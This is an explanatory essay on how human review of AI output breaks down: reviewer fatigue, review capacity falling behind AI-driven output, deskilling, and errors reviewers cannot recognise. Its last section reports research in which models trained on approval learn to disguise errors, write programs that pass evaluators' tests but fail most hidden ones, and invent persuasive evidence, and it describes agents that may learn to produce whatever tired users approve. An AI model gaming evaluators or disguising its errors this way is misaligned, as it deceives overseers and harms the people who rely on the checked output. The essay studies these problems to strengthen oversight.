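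The result depends on the assumed shape of the curve. If the catch rate never fell below 20%, reading all 300 drafts would catch three errors, more than reading 100. The formula also assumes that a long queue makes the reviewer worse at every draft in it, as it might if they hurried from the start. If the reviewer got worse only on later drafts, adding more drafts to the end of the queue could never reduce the total number of errors caught.

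Reviewing many harmless items can make a reviewer more likely to miss a dangerous one that comes later. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as deleting files. An AI guard scored each action for risk, allowed those below a threshold, and sent the rest to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer made no errors for a set number of reviews. After that, their reliability fell by two percentage points with each review until it reached 20%.

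In the simulation, safety rose as the guard sent more actions to the reviewer, but fell beyond a certain point. For a reviewer who could handle 50 reviews before tiring, the best policy was to send 72% of the actions, which let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when the guard sent every action. For reviewers who tired after 10 or 25 reviews, the best share to send was 64%.

As Turan acknowledges, the inverted U follows from the assumption about fatigue, and nobody has fitted the curve to real reviewers. The best shares don't carry over to ordinary use, because Turan chose hard cases and labelled two-thirds of the actions as needing approval or blocking. Anthropic's experiment suggests that a shorter queue would help only to a limited extent. Testers might have caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands even if every one had come early in a session.

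### Better models and rarer errors

A better model makes errors rarer, and the low-prevalence effect then makes reviewers more likely to miss each error that remains. The total number of missed errors can still fall. In the baggage experiment, targets became 50 times rarer while the miss rate rose fourfold, so the total number of missed targets would have fallen to about a twelfth.

Suppose, for example, that a clinic's old model gets 10% of drafts wrong and the clinic's reviewers miss 20% of those errors. In 10,000 drafts they catch 800 errors and miss 200. The clinic then gets a model that makes a fiftieth as many errors, and the reviewers' miss rate rises fourfold to 80%. The next 10,000 drafts contain 20 errors, of which the reviewers catch 4 and miss 16.

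Patients are much better off, since they receive 16 uncorrected errors instead of 200. But nearly all of the improvement comes from the model. With the old model, reviewers caught one error in every 12 or 13 drafts. Now they catch one in every 2,500, which at five minutes a draft is more than 200 hours of reading. Anyone would find it hard to stay attentive when errors are that rare, even on a well-staffed team.

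The clinic could also badly overestimate how safe it is. If it assumed that its reviewers would still catch 80% of errors, the rate it had measured with the old model, it would expect 4 errors to reach patients instead of 16. That mistake becomes more serious if the clinic uses the better model for riskier work, such as adjusting doses, because a person will check the result.

Reviewers would be misled too. They would see only 4 of the 20 errors in 10,000 drafts, and might conclude that the model was five times as reliable as it was. With the old model, they had seen 800 of 1,000 errors, so their impression was roughly right. Mackworth found that telling observers how well they were doing could reduce the vigilance decrement, but reviewers rarely hear about errors that nobody noticed.

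Reviewers who learned the job when models made frequent mistakes may catch more errors than colleagues who start with a model that is almost always right, if an effect found in vigilance studies also holds for text. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which people trained with frequent signals later detected more than people trained with rare ones, however common the signals were in the test. But in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, starting with three wrong figures in a row made no clear difference, though three examples are very little training.

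## When output grows faster than reviewing time

Reviewers who never got tired would still miss errors in work they had no time to read. A team has enough time only if:

outputs per day × minutes per check ≤ reviewers × usable minutes per day

Suppose a software firm produces 400 code changes a day and a proper check takes 15 minutes, so that checking them all would take 100 hours. Ten reviewers with four hours each have 40 hours, enough to spend six minutes on every change, or to check 160 properly and leave 240 unread. Even four hours a day is a generous assumption. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026, and the median developer reported reviewing for six to ten hours a week. If the firm's ten reviewers each spent eight hours a week, they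 would have less than two and a half minutes per change.

The firm could let changes wait. If the reviewers read 160 a day, the queue grows by 240 a day, and after four weeks it holds 4,800 changes, or 30 working days of reading. Waiting helps only if the overload is temporary. The firm could also skip review for some kinds of change, such as corrections to documentation. This is sensible if it knows which kinds are safe.

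When reviewers don't have time to check every change fully, they have to choose between skimming everything and reading a sample. If they have 40 hours for 400 changes, they can spend six minutes on each change or 15 minutes on each of 160 chosen at random. If a 15-minute check catches 60% of the errors in a change, reading the sample would catch 24% of all the errors. Skimming would catch about 31% if the chance of finding an error rises fastest at the start, as in Lijo's model of checking, but only about 9% if reviewers need the first five minutes just to understand a change.

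The second case may be closer to real code review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites research in which reviewers named understanding the change as their main difficulty. Patent offices provide some evidence that hurrying makes review worse. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a finding that when examiners get fewer hours per application after certain promotions, they search less and grant more patents, which are less likely on average to be valid.

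### Code review since 2025

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 code changes made at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes per engineer. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of changes as written by AI. The number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times.

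The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Applying those shares to the growth in volume gives a rough picture of where the extra changes went:

| Type of human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed, with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
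| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| All changes | 100 | 310 |

The number of human reviews with comments grew roughly in line with the number of reviewers, and the typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout. But most of the additional changes went through with a silent approval or no human review. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, so the company may have lost less scrutiny than the table suggests. AI tools also took over much of the reviewing, and the share of changes they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

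The code did not get obviously worse. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Human review may have been catching few serious defects, or the AI reviewers may have replaced it well enough. But the share of undone changes is a crude measure of quality, and it would not include a security flaw that nobody has noticed yet. He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

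Review has thinned in a similar way in public projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Bodkin and colleagues studied AI-related projects from 224 organisations and found that the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. However, human comments per line fell to 46% of their early-2024 level on those changes, and to 36% of that level on AI-assisted changes. The 36% figure is about what would result if reviewers wrote as many comments as before but spread them over nearly three times as much code. Some of the missing comments may have been trivial, since automated tools now handle many points of style before a person looks at the code.

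Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* covers 22,000 developers and compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. In the high-use quarters, the median wait for a review to begin was 156.6% longer, and the median time in review was 441.5% longer. Merges without any review rose by 31.3%, and the average change was 51.3% larger. Time in review can include pauses while the author replies or makes corrections, so reviewers were not necessarily reading for five times as long. Faros sells software for tracking engineering teams and reported only statistically significant relationships, so any measures that stayed the same are left out.

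The same report found that the number of incidents (such as outages) per change rose by 242.7%. Faros' *The AI code quality mirage* describes a later dataset in which incidents per change rose by only 14.5%, but incidents per month rose by 125.4%. Even if each change is nearly as safe as before, a company that makes many more changes will have more failures.

In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 56% of developers said that keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, and 22% said it had become easier. When asked how often their reviews were less thorough than they wanted, 47% said more often than before and 19% said less often. Only about 9% of those invited responded, and overloaded reviewers may have been either more eager to take part or too busy to do so.

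Findings about the AI-written changes themselves are less consistent. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), studies differ on whether such changes are larger, whether projects accept them as often, and whether they take more effort to review. Many of these studies used the same dataset but covered different agents and projects from it.

Many changes also need a person before the review step. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This suggests that partial autonomy saves little human time when output is growing quickly. If the number of changes tripled and 88% of them needed a person, people would have 2.6 times as many to handle as when every change needed one. The figure doesn't measure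 how many changes anyone read, because steering an agent is different from reviewing its finished code.

### Papers and security flaws

A conference that takes submissions from anyone has less control over how much it must review than a company, which can slow down its own developers. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had received about 800 submissions before its 2027 edition. By November 2026, its public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, showed 1,665.

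In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee said that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under its experimental rules, authors may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

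The limit of five reduces the load only from the most prolific authors, so it doesn't help when the number of authors grows. The video may do more, because it takes time to make and is hard to record convincingly without understanding the paper. It also gives reviewers something quick to check before starting a long proof. Other institutions have had similar surges. *Flow-by-Flow* reports that arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, limited each person to two submissions a month in 2026. It also reports that Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in the previous month.

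In computer security, AI can find flaws much faster than people fix them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) describes the security firm VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of the total were marked as fixed.

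Reviewing time accounts for only part of that gap. Some reports may have been recent, and some repairs may not have reached the list. A maintainer has to confirm that a flaw is real, write a repair, make sure it breaks nothing else and release it. Even if every report were correct and needed no checking, most of this work would remain, so a better model could lengthen the backlog by finding more genuine flaws.

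### Checking as the scarce input

Catalini and colleagues would expect these backlogs if the cost of producing work falls much faster than the cost of verifying it. They sort tasks by both costs and worry most about those that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. They also expect pay and profits to shift towards people who can verify machine output and firms willing to insure it.

In *The Supervision Paradox*, Naito (2026) assumes that people remain legally liable, that biology limits how much a person can check, and that competition keeps pushing AI output past that limit. Under these assumptions, review becomes nominal and expected losses rise with output. Naito proposes limiting output to what people can check, with daily caps on cases and a ban on approving them in batches. Naito therefore predicts that as AI becomes more capable, its autonomous use will shrink in fields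 where errors are very costly and results can't be verified mechanically.

In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito explains mathematically why hiring more reviewers only buys time. If the load grows by a share *g* each year and a team starts with *s* times the reviewing time it needs, it runs out after:

ln(*s*) / ln(1 + *g*) years

If the load grows by 30% a year, a team with twice the reviewing time it needs can keep up for 2.6 years. Doubling the number of reviewers adds another 2.6 years, and the next doubling adds the same but requires twice as many new people. If the load grew by 15% a year instead, the original team could keep up for about five years. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, volume grew so quickly that doubling the number of reviewers would have added less than a year if growth had continued at that pace.

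### How far the assumptions hold

The mathematics depends most on the load continuing to grow. That is plausible for patent offices and conferences, where anyone can submit, but less so for a hospital, where the number of scans depends on how many patients it treats. *Flow-by-Flow* accepts this and excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff from its argument. A software firm is in between, since it can decide it doesn't need 400 changes a day.

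The time each check takes can also change. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes the formal inspections that Fagan introduced in 1976, in which a trained moderator led a small team through the code. In some cases, these inspections found up to 80% of errors before testing. Later research found that reviewers discovered most defects while preparing alone, so teams could drop the meeting with little loss. Teams today may be able to cut much of their review time with just as little loss.

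AI-written code can also make each check slower. At the company with the doubling target, the median change grew from 35 lines to 61. In the survey, 49% of developers said it had become more common for authors to be unable to explain their own changes, while 26% said it had become less common. When authors don't understand their code, reviewers have to do part of the checking that the authors would otherwise have done.

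AI tools for reviewers have not removed the bottleneck so far. Of the surveyed developers who answered questions about using AI in review, 68% said it made them faster and 78% said it improved their reviews. Yet developers who used it found it slightly harder to keep up than those who did not. The tools probably did not cause the difficulty, since overloaded reviewers have more reason to try them.

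Naito objects to letting AI do the checking because a person must then verify the checker. But testing a checker on a few thousand examples takes far less time than reading every output, so this objection rules out AI checking only where the test results poorly predict how the checker will perform on new cases.

Liability does not require someone to read all of a language model's output. A manufacturer is liable for all its products even if it inspects only a few. Liability gives a firm a reason to limit the harm it causes, and insurance, automatic tests or a quick way to undo mistakes may do this more cheaply than another reviewer.

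Naito also argues that in high-loss fields the number of serious failures matters more than the rate. If a model fails a fifth as often but produces ten times as much, failures double. This is a good reason for caution when the extra output has little value, as with weak patent applications, but a weaker one when the output is medical advice for people who would otherwise have had none.

### What a sample can guarantee

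Checking a random sample is a good way to discover that something is going wrong often. If a share *p* of outputs is faulty and the faults are independent, the number of outputs a reviewer must check to have a given chance of finding at least one fault is:

ln(1 − chance) / ln(1 − *p*)

Bodkin and colleagues use this calculation to plan how many pieces of AI research to audit. The first two rows below are theirs, and the last applies the same formula to a much rarer fault.

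| Share of outputs that are faulty | Checks for a 90% chance of finding one | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 17 |
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 46,050 |

Suppose one in 10,000 of the software firm's changes contains a defect that could expose every customer's data. The firm makes 100,000 changes a year, so it can expect ten such defects. If its reviewers read 160 randomly chosen changes a day, they would need 288 days, more than a working year, to have a 99% chance of seeing at least one. Over a year, about six of the ten defects would get through even if the reviewers caught every defect they read, and seven or eight would if they caught 60%.

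A sample with no severe defects is only modestly reassuring. After about 19 working days, the reviewers would have read 3,000 changes. If they never missed a severe defect and found none, they could be 95% confident only that the rate was below one in 1,000, which would still allow up to 100 severe defects a year. If they caught 60% of such defects, they would need to read about 5,000 changes without finding one to be equally confident.

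Reviewing only a sample of outputs is safest when the firm can easily undo mistakes. If a new model starts writing faulty code in 5% of changes, the reviewers will almost certainly notice within a day, and the firm can revert the changes. Sampling helps much less when an agent leaks customers' records, because the firm can't undo the leak when reviewers discover it the next day.

The possibility of a check can also make people more careful with work that nobody ends up checking. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits in which independent experts question AI researchers about a piece of work without letting them use AI to answer. A failed audit would halt any release that depends on that work. They cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias. Nobody has yet tested whether the audits would have that effect.

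To catch more of the rare defects, the firm could read every change that affects logins, payments or customer records, and only a sample of the rest. This depends on knowing which changes are dangerous, and some of the old clues have become less reliable. One developer told Newman and colleagues that reviewers used to check code less rigorously if its author had a good record, but now had to treat every change as if an intern had written it. The firm would also need to choose its sample at random so that it could estimate how many dangerous changes it had wrongly classed as safe.

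## Whether reviewers keep the skill to check

A firm that sends only its riskiest code changes to people needs reviewers who can recognise serious flaws. Many of today's reviewers learned this by writing code and fixing their own mistakes. If models take over that work, people may gradually lose the ability to check it.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made this argument about industrial control rooms. Engineers automate the parts of a job they can and leave the rest to the operator, who has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operator no longer runs the process by hand, so a former expert may become a beginner again. Their knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. But the operator takes over only when something has gone wrong and the work is hardest, so they need more skill than usual despite having had less practice.

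Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators rarely have to step in. She also reported a concern that the first automated plants depended on skills their operators had learned by running plants manually, which later generations of operators would not have.

Doctors who review drafted replies stay more in practice than plant operators, because they still read patients' messages all day. But they no longer have to decide what a reply should contain before seeing a draft, and they need that skill to notice when a draft leaves out a question about pregnancy.

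### Experts, trainees and employers

Experts who stop practising can lose some of their skill, which researchers call deskilling. Trainees who start out working from a model's drafts may never learn the skill. An employer may also have nobody left who can check the work if its experts retire or it cuts their jobs.

An expert whose checking skills are rusty may recover them with some practice, while a trainee who never learned them may need years of training. An employer can hire experts from elsewhere, unless other employers have also stopped training them.

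A team of reviewers can get worse at catching errors even if no reviewer loses skill. Suppose a hospital has 40 reviewers who each catch 60% of errors. Four of them retire every year, and their replacements, who trained with AI, each catch 30%. The team's average catch rate falls to 45% after five years and 30% after ten.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021 to spot growths. Because the centres used the AI only on some days, the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without it in roughly the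 three months before its introduction and the three months after.

In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

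The AI may not have caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The doctors may also have been more rushed, but the researchers had no data on how long each one spent looking.

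Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before the centres had AI, although the difference could be due to chance. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, AI raised detection by about eight percentage points. If only the doctors' unaided skill had changed, the AI would probably have made up for more of the loss.

Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much over a few months for unrelated reasons. That is reasonable, but the doctors' experience also makes it less likely that they forgot how to recognise an adenoma. The researchers suspect that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and focused without it, which might be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge.

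A later Norwegian trial tested doctors after taking the AI away. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. They recorded how often each doctor found a growth at least 5 mm across:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
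| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate changed clearly between the first period and the last. But the margin of error for the experienced doctors is wide enough to allow a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. These doctors also gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they may not have relied on it much.

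Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and suggest that any deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result a reassuring signal. However, doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill.

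None of these studies measured how often doctors caught the AI's mistakes. How well doctors find growths unaided is still relevant, because they have to find any growth the AI fails to mark. The present evidence makes a temporary drop in experts' performance plausible but doesn't prove a lasting loss of skill.

### Programmers learning something new

There is stronger evidence that AI can stop people from learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to do two short tasks with or without an AI assistant. The tasks used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once, which none of the programmers had used before. The assistant could write the complete solution, and both groups could search the web. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

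The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or working out why code fails, which code reviewers need to do. Programmers without AI got more practice at debugging because they ran into more errors during the tasks, a median of three compared with one for those with AI. Those with AI were not clearly faster.

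How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
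| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The groups are very small and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been more eager to learn. Still, people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI, which suggests that using an assistant does not necessarily prevent learning.

More than half of the participants had at least seven years' experience, so experienced people can also fail to learn when they move to something new. But the session took about an hour and they had no reason to remember Trio afterwards, so the experiment can't show how much they would have known after a year of using it at work.

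The quiz also did not ask people to review an AI's code. The missing knowledge could still matter for review, because advanced programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment caught silent defects much more often than beginners did.

### Trainees who edit notes

Trainee doctors have the most left to learn of any doctors, and they also have a strong incentive to use AI scribes. *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026) cites a study in which scribes saved resident physicians 94 minutes of record-keeping per eight hours of scheduled time, compared with an average of 13 minutes for all clinicians who adopted them.

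Writing a note makes a trainee decide which facts matter and how they fit together. People tend to remember material better when they produce it than when they only read it. Raka and colleagues report that no study has measured whether trainees catch errors in AI-drafted notes, or whether they still develop the reasoning that writing notes used to teach. They add that trainees may learn the model's errors as facts.

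In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe*, 47 first-year medical students wrote their own notes on a consultation, then revised them using an AI's draft. The study therefore can't show what happens to students who start from the AI's draft. Junior doctors in *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation* expected to review and approve every note themselves, but they could still miss errors.

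In studies of other tasks, students missed many errors. In *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, a study of AI-assisted writing, 639 participants caught an average of 54% of 12 planted errors, which included invented citations and faulty logic. *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model* cites a finding by Waldock and colleagues that medical students identified AI errors with 56% accuracy even after training. Neither result shows a decline in skill, because students who learned without AI might have done no better.

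### The case against today's agents

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current AI agents weaken the abilities people need to oversee them, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent takes many steps quickly and asks the user to approve some of them. The user does less of the work, loses track of what is happening and gets less practice at judging it. They then rely on quick cues, such as whether an explanation sounds fluent.

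Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat users' approval as a sign of good work and train agents on it, agents may learn to produce whatever tired users approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. Those summaries would make the next check even weaker. This could happen without any developer intending it, but the paper does not measure whether it does.

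Much of the evidence cited for a lasting loss of skill concerns how people think while using AI. It includes programmers' accounts of losing touch with their code and an experiment that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. These findings don't show that people are less capable when they later work without AI, so the claim that oversight itself causes a lasting loss of skill goes further than the evidence.

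Their proposals still seem sensible. Developers would design agents to ask for approval only when a decision needs human judgement, and to group related actions so users can assess them together. Employers would have staff regularly work without AI, rotate them between assisted and unassisted tasks, and stop rewarding them for sheer output. Employers could also monitor how well people review, though Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance. They have not tested the proposals together.

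They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that following an agent through a long plan is much harder than judging a search result, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. That is a good reason to expect slow adaptation, but people can get better at checking. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants caught more silent defects after seeing their first results.

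### Skills that can go, and skills people can keep

Some skills may not be worth keeping. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz, partly because they expect remembering the exact form of commands to matter less as AI tools spread. Most programmers can't write the low-level instructions that a processor runs, and they rarely need to, because the software that produces those instructions is very reliable. A reviewer can safely lose a skill that they don't need for recognising errors, but it is hard to know in advance which skills those are. For example, doctors may learn to notice what is missing from a routine note by writing such notes themselves, even though the task looks clerical.

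People can also learn from AI. A trainee could write a note, then compare it with the model's version to see what they left out. However, doing better work with AI does not prove that someone has learned. Shen and Tamkin cite research by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants without a technical background did better at data science with AI, but lost the advantage when they no longer had AI.

Regular practice without the machine is the most obvious remedy. Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. She knew of one automated plant where operators switched to manual control on night shifts unless managers were present. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies rather than specific responses.

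Raka and colleagues propose something similar for medicine. Trainees would learn to write notes themselves before they start reviewing AI drafts. After that, they would still write some notes without AI and practise finding errors planted in simulated cases. If a resident saves 94 minutes a day, spread evenly over their notes, writing one note in ten without AI would take back about nine of those minutes. That seems modest, but nobody has established how much practice is enough.

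### What a long study would measure

To find out whether reviewers' catch rates fall over the years, researchers would need to know how many errors the drafts contained. They could plant known errors, record how many the reviewers corrected, and remove the rest before releasing the drafts. They would also need to count the correct drafts that reviewers introduced errors into, since a more suspicious reviewer may catch more errors without being more skilled.

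To show whether reviewers keep their skill, repeated tests would have to contain errors that are equally common and equally hard to spot. Otherwise, reviewers could appear to get worse only because a better model's errors were rarer or harder to see. Researchers could reuse a fixed set of old drafts in every test and add a separate set from the current model.

Testing reviewers without AI as well would help to explain any change:

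| Catch rate for planted errors | Performance without AI | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Stays the same | Less attention or too much trust in the model |
| Falls | Falls | Loss of skill |
| Stays the same | Falls | Loss of a skill that checking doesn't require |

Studies need a comparison group because reviewers' skills can also change as they age, gain experience and change jobs. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for a time with AI and for a time without it. That design would suit a temporary loss of skill, but if the loss lasts, doctors who use AI first will carry it into the period without AI. Researchers would then need to keep separate groups for years. One group could do a fixed share of its work without AI, while the other did as little as possible without it.

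The study would also have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 50%, researchers would need about 390 planted errors at the start and another 390 at the end, even if every error were an independent test. With 50 reviewers, each would need to see about eight errors at each date, which would mean reading about 800 drafts each time if one draft in 100 contained a planted error. Measuring the fall against a comparison group would take about twice as many errors in each group at each date.

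A study that follows the same reviewers over time would still miss the skill lost when new people replace them. To measure that loss, researchers would need to test new recruits each year and keep the results of people who leave. In the hospital with 40 reviewers, a study that tracked only the original staff would show a steady catch rate of 60% while the team's average fell by half.

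## Errors the reviewer cannot recognise

A skilled reviewer with plenty of time will still approve an error that looks right to them. A doctor who believes an outdated dose is current won't catch the error by rereading the draft. Such errors may make up a growing share of models' mistakes, partly because of how developers train the models.

### What training on approval rewards

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer adjusts the first to score well with the second. Raters mark down the errors they notice, but an answer with an error they overlook gets the same score as a correct one. Training therefore removes noticeable errors fastest, and it can reward a model for making its errors harder to notice, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive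 anyone.

Suppose a clinic's model gets 100 replies in 1,000 wrong. Fifty of the errors are obvious, and reviewers catch 90% of them, or 45. The other 50 are subtle, and reviewers catch 30%, or 15. If the raters whose ratings train the model notice the same errors as reviewers, training might correct those 60 errors. Or it might teach the model to make the 45 obvious ones look right without correcting them.

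| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| Training corrects errors | 5 | 35 | 15 | 25 |
| Training disguises errors | 5 | 95 | 33 | 67 |

If training corrects errors, patients receive fewer wrong replies, even though the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 60% to about 38%. If training instead disguises errors, the model is wrong as often as before and reviewers miss many more of its mistakes.

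Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found evidence that models can learn to disguise their errors. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write short programs. They rewarded the first according to predicted human ratings and the second for passing two easy tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly judged programs by trying a few simple tests.

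The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. These evaluators did not know whether an output came from before or after the training. Training raised their approval by between 6 and 14 percentage points, but the models barely became more accurate. On questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators became much less likely to withhold approval:

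| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong outputs not approved, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Ratings of similar answers | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Reading | General chatbot ratings | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programming | Two easy tests | 70.4% | 52.1% |

Each reading question had only two possible answers, so evaluators who guessed would have been wrong half the time. After the training on ratings of similar answers, they were wrong 58.5% of the time.

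Evaluators who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it, but its wrong programs could pass every test they wrote and were also harder to read. In one example, the trained model's program passed all the evaluators' tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its error was easy to find. On the reading task, the trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics.

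Some of this reflects the study's design. Evaluators had three minutes for passages of about 5,000 tokens (words and parts of words), too little time to read them, so they had to rely on the model's argument. Passing two easy tests is also a crude substitute for human approval, though it matched the evaluators' verdicts nearly as well as the evaluators agreed with each other. Both models were tiny by today's standards, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to how large it would be in current models.

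Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding models for being correct. Those models improved at the task, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. Developers can do this only on tasks where they can easily check correctness, which are the tasks where reviewers need the least help.

The researchers also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at finding flaws in the code of a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on errors that arose from ordinary training. Tests that use planted errors could similarly overstate how well human reviewers perform, because planted errors may be easier to spot than errors that have already got past a model's raters.

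### Explanations that persuade

A well-written explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested explanations written by GPT-4V, a much larger model than those Wen and colleagues trained. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026, and the Columbia DBMI article mentioned earlier is based on this research. The researchers did not compare GPT-4V with and without approval training, so they can't show whether such training made it persuasive.

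In the first of two experiments, 623 people with no medical background each looked at 12 photographs of skin. They had to decide whether each showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. An image classifier suggested an answer, which was right for 10 of the 12. Some participants saw only its answer and stated confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that mattered most, a set of similar images, or an explanation by GPT-4V. The table shows how much their accuracy changed, in percentage points, once they had the AI's help:

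| What participants saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Compared with the answer alone, the written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted another 6.5 when it was wrong. People followed the AI more, but they did not get better at telling its good answers from its bad ones.

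They still gained on average, by 7.7 points with the explanation and 4.8 without it, because the AI was usually right. On these figures, the answer alone would be better only if the AI were wrong more than about 42% of the time. The explanation is therefore worth having for someone who just wants the right answer, but not for an organisation that relies on that person to catch the AI's errors.

GPT-4V rarely described anything that was not in the photograph. In one case the classifier had misclassified a harmless mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation was that one half of the mole did not match the other. The mole did look abnormal, so a lay person who checked the explanation against the photograph could find some support for it.

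In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the disease in each photograph. Without help, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI raised this by about 21 percentage points, and its wrong answers did almost no harm. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person may use the explanation to form an opinion.

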